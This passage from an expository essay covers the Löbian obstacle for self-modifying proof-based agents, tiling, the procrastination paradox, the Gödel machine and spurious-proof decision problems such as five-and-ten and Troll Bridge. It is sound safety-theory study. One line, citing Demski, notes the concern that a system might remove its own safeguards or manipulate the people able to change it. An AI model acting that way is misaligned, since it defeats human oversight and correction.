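A probability of 1/2 also doesn't show why the check is uncertain. If the check has read only part of a client's file, reading the rest could move its estimate close to 0 or 1. If the message is about the check's own refusal, the firm can instead fix the decision in advance, or the agent can delete the sentence about the refusal and send the regulator a message whose truth doesn't depend on the check.

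## Systems that act only on a proof that the act is safe

Among acts that a well-calibrated check rates 99% likely to be admissible, about one in a hundred is not. Some designs therefore require a proof. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that combines a safe default with a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be any program, even an untrusted one. It proposes an act together with a formal proof that the act is admissible, which here means that its expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is at least as high as the default's. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent performs the act. Otherwise it takes the default, such as doing nothing.

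If the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, a bad suggester can waste opportunities but can't make the agent do worse than its default. This is because the agent either takes the default or performs an act that the system has proved to be at least as good. The developers can see this, but difficulties arise when the agent needs to use the same argument itself.

### Relying on a successor's proofs

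Suppose the proposed act is to install a new version of the agent, with the same design but a faster suggester. The agent can justify this if it proves that the new version's default is at least as good as the old version's, and that the new version will never do worse than its own default. For example, if the old default has an expected utility of 0.5 and the new one 0.6, installing the new version has an expected utility of at least 0.6.

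Comparing the defaults is an ordinary question about the world. To prove the other claim, the agent has to repeat the developers' argument. The new version will either take its default or perform an act it has proved to be at least as good, so the agent needs the principle "If the new version's system proves that an act is at least as good as the default, then it is." When both versions use the same proof system, the agent is vouching for its own system. An agent that never changes its code also needs the principle if its plans rely on its own later approvals. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as just another choice about which program will act next.

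The agent would not need the principle if it could predict exactly what the new version would do in every situation, but then it would have little use for a new version. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee all its moves, since that would have required them to be world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that its moves would be aimed at winning. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), named this kind of abstract reasoning about a more intelligent successor after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

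Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent tiles if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent cannot prove that these versions' conclusions will be true. It is named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

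### Löb's theorem

Let □A stand for "the system proves A". Löb's theorem is that if the system proves "□A → A", then it already proves A. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Such systems meet three conditions:

- If the system proves A, it also proves □A, because it can carry out the check of the proof.
- The system proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
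- The system proves that if □A, then □□A.

For the proof of the theorem, suppose the system proves □A → A for some statement A. Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences provides a sentence L that is equivalent to "If the system proves L, then A", or □L → A. The system can then reason as follows:

1. L implies □L → A. By the first two conditions, □L therefore implies □□L → □A.
2. By the third condition, □L implies □□L. So □L implies □A.
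3. By assumption, □A implies A. So □L implies A.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
5. Since the system has proved L, it also proves □L. By step 3, it proves A.

The agent can therefore prove "If my system proves this act safe, it is safe" only for acts it can already prove safe. It needs this principle for acts its successor has yet to consider, but it can't prove the principle for those acts. If A is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □A → A means that the system is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

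Developers cannot fix this by adding the principle as an axiom for every statement. Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system too, so that system would prove everything. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this includes the statement that every possible act is at least as good as the new version's default. The verifier would then accept proofs for terrible acts.

Löb's theorem also applies to messages about the check's own verdict, if the check approves exactly the messages that its system proves. It settles the case of "The system proves this message", which could apparently be either true or false, like the earlier message that reports its own approval. Because of what the message states, the system can prove that if the message is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves the message, and the check approves it. The message "The system does not prove this message"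 is Gödel's unprovable sentence. A consistent system never proves it, so it is true but the check never approves it, which makes the check incomplete without causing a contradiction.

### Delegating a proof

The obstacle also affects simpler forms of delegation. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine M that may perform a certain act once it has proved a statement A. M builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can conclude that A is provable, but without the principle it can't conclude that A is true. It has to obtain the assistant's proof and check every line, although it can already predict that the check will succeed. M may even be unable to rely on its own results, because it might have a short proof that a proof of A exists while the proof of A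 itself is too long for any computer to write out.

Developers can solve both problems by changing M's licence so that a proof of "A is provable" permits the same act as a proof of A. Weaver gives two cases in which this change is not enough. In one, M proves "A is true or A is provable". Either alternative should permit the act, but M may be unable to prove either separately.

The other case involves a statement about all numbers. For each number n, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1." The system can prove that it proves A(n) for every n. If n encodes no such proof, a routine calculation proves A(n), and if n does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. But if M could infer that A(n) is true for every n from the fact that the system proves each A(n), it would have proved its own system's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

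Developers could also write the trust into the agent's rules by telling it to treat any successor as acceptable if the successor acts only on proofs from the same system and has a default at least as good as the agent's own. This works if the proof system is sound, but the developers have to vouch for that because the agent can't. The agent also can't use this rule to adopt a better proof system.

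### Successors with weaker systems

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest remedy, which Fallenstein and Soares also describe, therefore uses a series of increasingly strong systems. T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can justify installing a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the principle that T₆ is sound. That successor can then justify installing one that uses T₅.

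After seven such steps, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another successor in this way. Starting from a higher-numbered theory only delays this. Since continuing unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, an agent that started from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and made one choice per second would reach T₀ in less than twelve days. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, although self-improvement was meant to produce better reasoners.

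An endless series of systems, each trusting the next, would avoid the countdown. But an agent with unlimited trust in its successors may never do what it should.

### A task that every version leaves to the next

Suppose an agent's only goal is that it presses a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button, which is its default, or wait. It may wait only if it proves that it will still press the button eventually. If the agent can rely on its own later proofs, it can reason as follows:

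1. If it waits now, it will face the same choice at the next step, with the same code.
2. At that step, it will either press the button or wait again.
3. If it presses the button, it achieves the goal.
4. If it waits again, it will have proved that it eventually presses the button. Since it trusts its own proofs, it can conclude that it does.
5. In either case it achieves the goal, so it may wait now.

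At the next step nothing has changed, so the agent repeats the argument and waits again. It never presses the button, a failure called the procrastination paradox. Each version of the agent justifies waiting by relying on a later version to press the button or to have a good reason not to.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent must press the button by step 100, it can't wait at step 100, so its proof at step 99 that it will press the button is correct. Discounting future rewards also works. If pressing the button is worth 1 now but only 0.9 at the next step, and less after that, then waiting can't be as good as pressing it now. A participant in the online discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thinks discounting would probably help, but doubts that every goal should include it, because it would make a wonderful civilisation that died after some finite time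 almost as good as one that lasted forever.

An agent that uses ZFC without the extra principle never gets past step 4. It can't use its future self's proof to conclude that it will press the button later, so it takes its default action and presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see a benefit in the Löbian obstacle, and warn that a remedy must not bring the paradox back. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest remedies are inconsistent, and weaker ones may let an agent procrastinate forever.

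The paradox also arises outside formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that it affects the probabilistic logic of Christiano and his co-authors in almost the same form, and that it also arises for agents that use reflective oracles. In each case the system can be consistent and still be wrong about the button, because no finite wait contradicts the statement that the agent will press it eventually.

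### Trusting successors without end

The same problem limits infinite series of proof systems. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It concerns an infinite series of systems that all include ordinary arithmetic and in which each proves the next one sound. All of these systems have only nonstandard models, which means that they can be true only of number systems containing extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary ones. So each of them proves something false about the ordinary numbers. For example, such a system might prove that the agent presses the button at some step n, although this is true of no ordinary step. (The proof assumes that arithmetic can define the series, as it can for any series that a program generates.)

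Partial trust avoids this result. Fallenstein constructed an infinite series of sound systems in which each proves the next one reliable for statements of the form "For every step t, condition C holds", where a program can check C for each t. For example, C could be "Up to step t, the agent has not destroyed the world." The statement that the agent eventually presses the button does not have this form, because no check could refute it. An agent can therefore rely indefinitely on its successors' proofs about avoiding a disaster, but not on their proofs that somebody will eventually complete a task.

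Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to agents that compare expected rewards over an infinite future, provided later rewards count for less and a program can compute all the quantities. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each reward is at most 1, the rewards after the tenth step can add no more than 1/1,024 in total. A claim that one infinite future is at least as good as another then becomes an infinite list of finite comparisons, as the method requires. They still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

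A page on open problems, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, compares some other remedies from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work. In one, Marcello's Waterfall, the agent trusts its future self to achieve the goal, so it falls into the procrastination paradox. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox. Parametric polymorphism also avoids it by using the fact that an agent and its successor construct their proofs at different times, but it is still only a partial solution.

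### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the standard design for a self-improving agent that acts on proofs. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is an agent with a suggester and a verifier, and its default is to continue as a Gödel machine. It faces the Löbian obstacle when it considers a successor that uses the same proof system.

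The machine also has difficulty justifying a rewrite, because it has to prove that rewriting is better than the default of continuing unchanged. It can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could later accept an invalid argument for any policy, which might by luck be the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove in general that a rewrite would be better.

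A Gödel machine may still be able to rewrite itself. Fallenstein and Soares show only that their own method of justifying rewrites fails for it. If the machine could prove that continuing unchanged would be worth at most 0.8, whatever it later accepted, and that a rewrite would be worth 0.9, it could justify the rewrite.

### Improvements that a proof checker misses

The Löbian obstacle can block an update that seems obviously safe. A different limitation affects even a checker that never has to judge a successor's proofs. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that accepts an update only with a proof, in a fixed sound system, that the new program is better than the old one. Checking a finished proof takes finitely many steps, so the gate always reaches a decision. It never accepts a false improvement, but they show that it must miss infinitely many real ones.

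In their argument, a program again scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, so an improvement replaces a program that scores 0 with one that scores 1. Running the new program for long enough will confirm that it scores 1. But the old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and no finite run can confirm that.

The gate must miss some improvements. Suppose it missed none, and consider a new program that outputs 1. A computer could list every old program that the gate would let the new program replace by working through all proofs in order of length. These would be exactly the programs that score 0. A second computer could list the programs that score 1 by running all programs side by side. Every program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, which would reveal its score. But no procedure can determine this score for every program, because doing so would solve a version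 of the halting problem.

If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add them to its list of approvals by hand, and the new gate would miss none. That is impossible, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

With this score, the system misses an improvement only when the old program runs forever and the system can't prove that it does. If the old program stops with a wrong answer and the new one outputs 1, a record of both runs is enough for a proof. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a proof checker would miss many of the updates that developers care about. Other standards can make it harder to find proofs about both the old and the new program. For example, if an improved program has to give the right answer on every input, no finite number of runs can confirm that it does.

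### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver proposes to address the delegation problems by changing what permits the agent to act. He adds the word "assertible" to the proof system, meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer from a statement that it is assertible, but it doesn't include the reverse principle, which Weaver calls release, that every assertible statement is true.

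Weaver leaves out release because of the sentence L, "This sentence is not assertible." If L were true, it would be assertible by the rule just given, which contradicts what L states. The system therefore proves that L is false. With release, the system could also prove that L is not assertible, because if L were assertible, it would be true and therefore not assertible. That is what L states, so the system would have proved both L and its negation. For statements about assertibility, he also has to drop the rule that every statement is either true or false, since it would lead to similar trouble.

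The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Licensing the agent to act when it proves that A is assertible solves all four delegation problems. For example, suppose the agent proves "A is true or A is provable." A is assertible in either case, so the agent may act. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetic statement is assertible. Developers who accept ordinary arithmetic therefore have good reason to trust the licence, although the agent can't derive this reason itself.

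The licence doesn't let the agent fully trust its successors' conclusions. Suppose each version may wait once it proves that "The agent eventually presses the button" is assertible. If a later version has such a proof, the present version can infer only that it is assertible that this statement is assertible. The present version can't generally remove the extra layer, because assertibility satisfies the three conditions used in the proof of Löb's theorem. This limit also keeps the agent from waiting forever.

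### Weaker arithmetic and shorter proofs

The logician Dan Willard instead weakened the arithmetic. Some of his systems can prove the consistency of their own ordinary proofs, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a sum, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to reason about programs, since even adding the running times of two programs assumes that the sum exists. The agent also needs more than consistency, because a consistent system may still prove that the agent will eventually press the button when it never will. Willard's systems can establish only an approximation to the principle that whatever they prove is true.

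Suppose a successor may use only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols. For any statement A, the agent can then prove "If there is a proof of A with at most 1,000 symbols, then A is true" by examining every string of that length or less. If one of them proves A, the agent has its own proof of A, and if none does, the successor can't have one either. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so this method is useless in practice.

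The agent would need a single short argument that covers all large limits at once. Andrew Critch's parametric bounded version of Löb's theorem (2016) rules out much of this approach. Roughly, suppose a system proves by one general argument that, for every large k, a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof within a certain length. If that length grows fast enough with k, the system also proves p(k) for all large k. Löb's theorem therefore also constrains agents with limited time and memory.

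Critch uses Löb's theorem to show how such agents can cooperate. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If there is a short proof that both cooperate, each will find it, and both will cooperate. Löb's theorem turns this implication into a proof that both cooperate, so they do cooperate when their search limits are large enough. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof can mislead an agent that reasons about its own choice.

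### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists often use logics of knowledge or belief, instead of formal proof, to describe agents. If □A means "the agent believes A", the three conditions for Löb's theorem require the agent to believe every theorem of the logic, to believe whatever follows from its beliefs, and to believe that it has the beliefs it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics become inconsistent once such an agent can form self-referential sentences.

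The reason is that these logics also include a principle of trust. In the standard logics of knowledge, whatever the agent knows is true. The usual logic of belief, KD45, assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. Combined with Löb's theorem, either assumption leads to a contradiction.

The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle and, it argues, still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to drop at least one of the assumptions that produce the obstacle, such as that agents always know what they believe. Dropping one may be reasonable for people, who overlook consequences of their beliefs and sometimes don't know what they believe. It helps less with an agent that relies on formal proofs, because the three conditions are then mathematical facts about its proof system, which its designers can't simply remove.

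### How far the results extend to other agents

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world. They defend the model because it suits reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use some form of logic when they need very high confidence in a program. Critics reply that people usefully predict their own future behaviour without first proving that their reasoning is sound. This is a good objection to the claim that the Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from planning at all. But the obstacle concerns agents that may act only on certainty, which this kind of self-prediction does not provide.

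Proofs about modified code may nevertheless become more practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models is a reason to reconsider programs that can inspect and change themselves. Amin proposes requiring each change to carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as its code changes. If the system may not change the proof checker, no version has to prove its own checker sound, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The obstacle returns if the system may replace the checker with one that uses an equally strong proof system.

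Others have moved away from proof as the basis for action. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such agents could in principle assign probabilities to mathematical claims, as logical induction does. Demski's practical concern is that developers have to ensure that a system with good properties will not be motivated to remove its own safeguards, whether by changing its code or by manipulating the people who could change it.

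## Choosing while predicting one's own choice

To choose well, an agent has to estimate the outcome of each option, including the options it won't take. If it can also work out which option it will take, its estimates for the others can be badly wrong. Critch's programs use a self-fulfilling proof to cooperate, and a similar proof can make an agent choose the worse of two options.

### Five dollars or ten

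Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows the rules of the game and its own source code, and it works as follows:

```
search for a proof of a statement of the form
    "if the agent takes five, it gets x,
     and if the agent takes ten, it gets y",
    where x is greater than y
if the search finds one, take five
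otherwise, take ten
```

Five dollars is less than ten, so the search should apparently fail and the agent should take the $10. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes five, it gets $5, and if the agent takes ten, it gets nothing." The proof system can reason about the agent's code like this:

1. Suppose the system proves P. The agent's search then succeeds, so the agent takes five.
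2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take ten. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if the system proves P, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

The agent finds this proof, or another that favours five, and takes the $5. (Because the search has a limit, a full derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such as Critch's.)

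The proof contains no mistake. From the rules of the game, the system can also prove "If the agent takes ten, it gets $10." This is compatible with "if I take ten, I get nothing," and together they imply that the agent doesn't take ten, which is true. The fault lies in the agent's design, which treats "if I take ten, I get nothing" as an estimate of what ten is worth. That statement is true only because the agent doesn't take ten, so it can't be used to estimate the value of taking the $10 bill. Like the message that reports its own approval, it is true once the agent acts on it, but here the agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

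Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent is biased, since it takes the $10 only when its search fails. A fairer agent could look for proofs about both options, shortest first, and take the one with the higher proved payoff. In this game it would quickly find the straightforward proofs and take the $10. But if the rules paid the $10 only after a long calculation that always had the same result, the straightforward proof would have to follow the calculation and would become much longer. The misleading proof would stay about the same length, because it depends only on the agent not taking the $10.

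*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) makes this point about length and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. In UDT (updateless decision theory), an agent asks what would follow if its own algorithm returned each possible choice. In the post's main example, a separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent follows the recommendation only if the proof is valid. That program can use Löb's theorem in the same way to find a valid proof that the $5 option is best.

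In Fallenstein and Soares's design, an untrusted suggester can't make the agent do worse than its default, but this guarantee assumes that the default has a definite expected utility even when the agent doesn't take it. If the agent instead estimated the default's value from a conditional like the one about the $10, a valid proof could lead it to choose something worse than the default.

### Uncertainty and experiments

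Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To find the probability of an outcome given that it takes ten, an agent divides the probability that both happen by the probability that it takes ten. If the agent is certain that it will take five, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but its value may still not be sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it will take the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Taking the right path would mean that it was damaged, and a damaged agent would probably fare badly in other ways. The agent therefore expects the right path to go badly and takes the left, even if the right path is better.

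The agent could learn more by occasionally choosing at random, if it can't predict when it will do so. Even then, taking an action rarely and at random can have a different result from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would not hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. If its random thefts succeeded, the agent would therefore wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing would succeed too.

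### Taking any option the agent proves it will refuse

Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that blocks the misleading proof. Before estimating any payoffs, the agent checks whether its system proves that it will not take some option. If so, it takes that option immediately. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) sets out this rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe". His agent has an oracle that reports whether a given statement is provable, so it needs no limit on its search for proofs.

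In the five-and-ten problem, a sound system never proves that taking ten yields nothing. If it did, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take ten, because it proves that taking ten yields $10. The rule would then make the agent take ten, and the system would have proved something false. The only payoffs it proves are therefore $5 for five and $10 for ten, so the agent takes the $10.

The rule makes the agent a contrary program, one that takes any option its system proves it will refuse. Its system therefore can't prove which bill it will take, since a proof that it takes ten would also prove that it refuses five. Someone who assumes that the system is sound can still follow the argument above and predict the choice correctly. More generally, if the system proves a payoff for every option, Slepnev's agent takes the option with the highest proven payoff. If the system can't prove a payoff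 for some option, the agent has no answer.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that something like this rule is unavoidable for one class of agents. These agents try possible payoffs for each option in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. If the proof system proved that an agent refuses an option, it would also prove every possible payoff for that option, and the agent would keep whichever payoff it tried first. An agent that tries the highest payoff first would therefore take that option, or another it had also proved it would refuse, contradicting the proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees these agents the best result in every game.

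*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a method that also searches from the best outcome downwards. It works when an agent evaluates its own choice, but it can fail when the agent evaluates another program. In the paper's example, a program can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. The system proves that the program doesn't choose Medium, and so also proves "If the program chooses Medium, the result is 3." An evaluator that considers Medium before High then reports Medium as the best choice. The rule doesn't prevent this error because the program being evaluated doesn't follow it.

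Benson-Tilsen also finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also has no obvious version for agents that use probabilities. If such an agent is told to take any option to which it assigns probability 0, this may only raise that probability to something smaller than every positive fraction in the probabilistic logic of Christiano and his co-authors.

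### A bridge the agent will not cross

The rule can itself lead to a misleading proof. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that gains 10 by crossing a bridge safely and 0 by staying off it. If the agent assigns probability 0 to crossing, the rule makes it cross, and if it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, the rule makes it stay. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected value, and stays if the two are equal. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule, in which case the agent loses 10.

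The agent is certain of everything its system proves. Let C be the statement "If the agent crosses, the bridge blows up."

1. Suppose the system proves C. The agent is then certain of C.
2. Suppose the agent also crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected value, because crossing would be worth −10 and staying 0. It must have crossed because of the rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if the system proves C, then C is true.
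4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves C.

The agent stays off the bridge. Yet if its reasoning is consistent, the rule never makes it cross, and it could have crossed safely and gained the expected value. The agent would refuse whatever probability it assigned to its own inconsistency, even if the explosion caused a loss of only 0.000001. A learning agent based on logical induction might cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and stop.

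A reader of the post objected that the reasoning is sane, since crossing would be a sign that something was wrong with the agent. The reply compares the agent to a chess player, who should work out what would follow a move on the board without assuming that anyone who made it must be insane and will play the rest of the game terribly. A player who assumed this might reject a good move only because she expects to reject it.

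I find the reply persuasive as a criticism of how the agent estimates the value of crossing, but it doesn't supply a better method.

Dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which is much more common, according to the post. The post therefore leaves open whether agents need a different account of the options they don't take or must accept failures like this one.

### Deciders that cannot foresee all their decisions

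The rule stops an agent's own system from proving what the agent will choose. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that a universal decider can't foresee all its decisions anyway. Given a question, a decider answers yes or no, or never answers. A universal decider can also simulate any decider, including itself, so someone can ask it what it will decide about a given question.

Lloyd extends the halting argument to show that no program can predict every decider's answer to every question, including whether the decider will answer at all. A universal decider must therefore sometimes fail to answer when asked about its own future decisions.

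A deadline makes the decisions computable, because silence at the deadline can count as no. But predicting them may take longer than the deadline allows. Suppose a method could always report, by the deadline, what any decider would answer by that deadline. A programmer could build a decider g that takes a number k, uses the method to find what decider k answers to question k, and gives the opposite. Lloyd assumes g meets the same deadline, since reversing an answer adds almost no work. When g receives its own number, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

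Lloyd concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than being oneself. His proof supports a weaker claim, that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does. If a decider waits a thousand steps and then always answers no, anyone who reads its code can predict the answer immediately. In Lloyd's own example, he felt free to order anything at a restaurant in Santa Fe until he chose, but his wife knew he would order his usual chile rellenos.

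Lloyd suggests that these limits on self-prediction explain why people feel free even if physical laws determine their decisions. His "Turing test" checks whether a decider reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, can model itself, and can't predict its own decisions. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, but a phone's operating system might pass. Lloyd stresses that passing would not make it conscious. These limits don't protect the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because a decider that can't predict all its decisions may still be able to predict that one.

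### Death in Damascus

Some choices can undermine themselves even when no formal proof is involved. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) brought into decision theory the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, because their appointment is in Aleppo the next day, and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day.

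Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions of where he will be. He survives only if he is in the other city. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the payoffs are:

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. The man can't change what is in the book, so under this theory he should go wherever he thinks the book doesn't send Death. But his own plans are evidence about where the book sends Death.

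Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, and let x be the man's probability of going to Aleppo. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. If x is 0.9, he gives himself an 82% chance of surviving in Damascus and an 18% chance in Aleppo, so he should stay. If he then becomes 90% sure that he will stay, the figures reverse and he should go, so each recommendation becomes wrong once he expects to follow it.

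Unlike the contrarian with the two notes, the man doesn't know the prediction, because Death tells him the day but not the city.

### Choices that survive being chosen

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that still look best on the assumption that one has chosen them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities that the agent would have after learning that it will do A. Act A is ratifiable if

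U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B.

Jeffrey wanted to handle cases such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Whatever the agent expects to do, taking both boxes would add $1,000 to what it gets, so only taking both is ratifiable. Slepnev's proof-based agent takes only the closed box, because it proves that it gets $1,000,000 if it does so and $1,000 if it takes both.

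Neither city is a ratifiable choice in Death in Damascus. If the man goes to Aleppo, he has a 0.1 chance of surviving there and would have had a 0.9 chance in Damascus. The chances are reversed if he stays in Damascus.

Skyrms shows that this can make some assumptions about self-knowledge inconsistent. Suppose someone is certain that she will maximise expected utility and knows which act she would choose after anything she might learn first. Skyrms proves that she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. If no act is ratifiable, no set of probabilities can meet all these conditions, so the contradiction is only in the description, as with the town's gardener.

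### Deliberation that settles on indecision

If the man can choose the city by tossing a fair coin that Death can't predict, that mixed choice is ratifiable. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms instead treats deliberation as a process that can end in a mixture. The agent starts with a probability for each act. It evaluates the acts, raises the probabilities of those that look better than its current mixture, revises its beliefs about the world accordingly, and evaluates the acts again.

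For the man in Damascus, the advantage of Aleppo over Damascus is 0.8 − 1.6x, where x is his probability of going to Aleppo. Suppose he starts with x = 0.9 and each time changes x by half this advantage. Then x moves from 0.9 to 0.58, 0.516 and 0.503, and approaches 1/2. This is a fixed point, because at 1/2 both cities look equally good and he has no reason to change his mind. If he changes x by 1.25 times the advantage instead, x alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, like the verdict on a negating message. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, but that smooth adjustment leads to the equilibrium.

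The fixed point can differ from 1/2. In a game that Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and puts a penalty on that act, 50 for act 1 or 100 for act 2. The other act carries no penalty. If the demon is always right, the two acts look equally good when the agent's probability of act 1 is 2/3, because their expected penalties, 50 × 2/3 and 100 × 1/3, are equal.

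Armendt argues for deliberating in this way because a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs a person has at the time. He applies this to the philosopher Andy Egan's supposed counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary considers shooting her rival, which is worth 10 if she hits him and −10 if she misses, while not shooting is worth 0. She thinks she would hit, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Egan objects that causal decision theory recommends shooting. Armendt replies that the theory recommends this only while Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot. As she becomes inclined to shoot, she gains evidence that she has the lesion, and the recommendation changes.

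The man still doesn't know where to go when he reaches an equilibrium of indecision. *Dynamic Deliberation* interprets the probabilities as the best estimate of what the agent would do if it had to choose in that state. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks decision theory should provide instructions for building an ideal agent, including what it should do when no option is ratifiable.

Being undecided also differs from tossing a coin. Suppose the man could pay a small fee for a coin that Death can't predict. *Dicing with death* finds that the only equilibrium for a causal decision-maker is to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. He thinks each city already gives him a 1/2 chance of survival, so the coin wouldn't improve his odds. But if Death also predicts how people break ties, nine in ten of those who refuse the coin will die, compared with half of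 those who use it. A designer who knew this in advance would have good reason to build an agent that pays the fee.

### Can an agent assign a probability to its own act?

Skyrms's account requires the man to have a probability of going to Aleppo while he is still deciding. Some philosophers object that nobody can deliberate about an act and also assign it a probability. One argument concerns bets, a standard way to measure probabilities. Offering the man a large enough prize for going to Aleppo may change his decision, so his response doesn't reveal how likely he previously thought he was to go. Another argument is that the choice is up to him, so a forecast of it can't help him make it, and if he treats the forecast as settling the matter, he has stopped deliberating.

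The argument about bets shows that bets are a poor way to measure this probability, but not that the probability doesn't exist. A friend could have evidence about where the man will go, and the man could have the same evidence. The forecast is also useful here, because what he is likely to do is evidence about what is in the book.

Skyrms gives another reason to assign probabilities to acts. The same act can be a future consequence when someone makes a plan, an option when the time comes, and afterwards a fact about the past. An agent planning on Monday may need a probability that it will send a message on Friday. A critic could accept this and still deny that the agent has such a probability on Friday, while it is deciding. Joyce, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation Revisited*, connects the dispute with what Huw Price calls "Ramsey's ultimate contingency", after Frank Ramsey's idea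 that a person's present action is open in a way that nothing else is.

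## Limits on what is judged: time bounds, restricted languages and checks during execution

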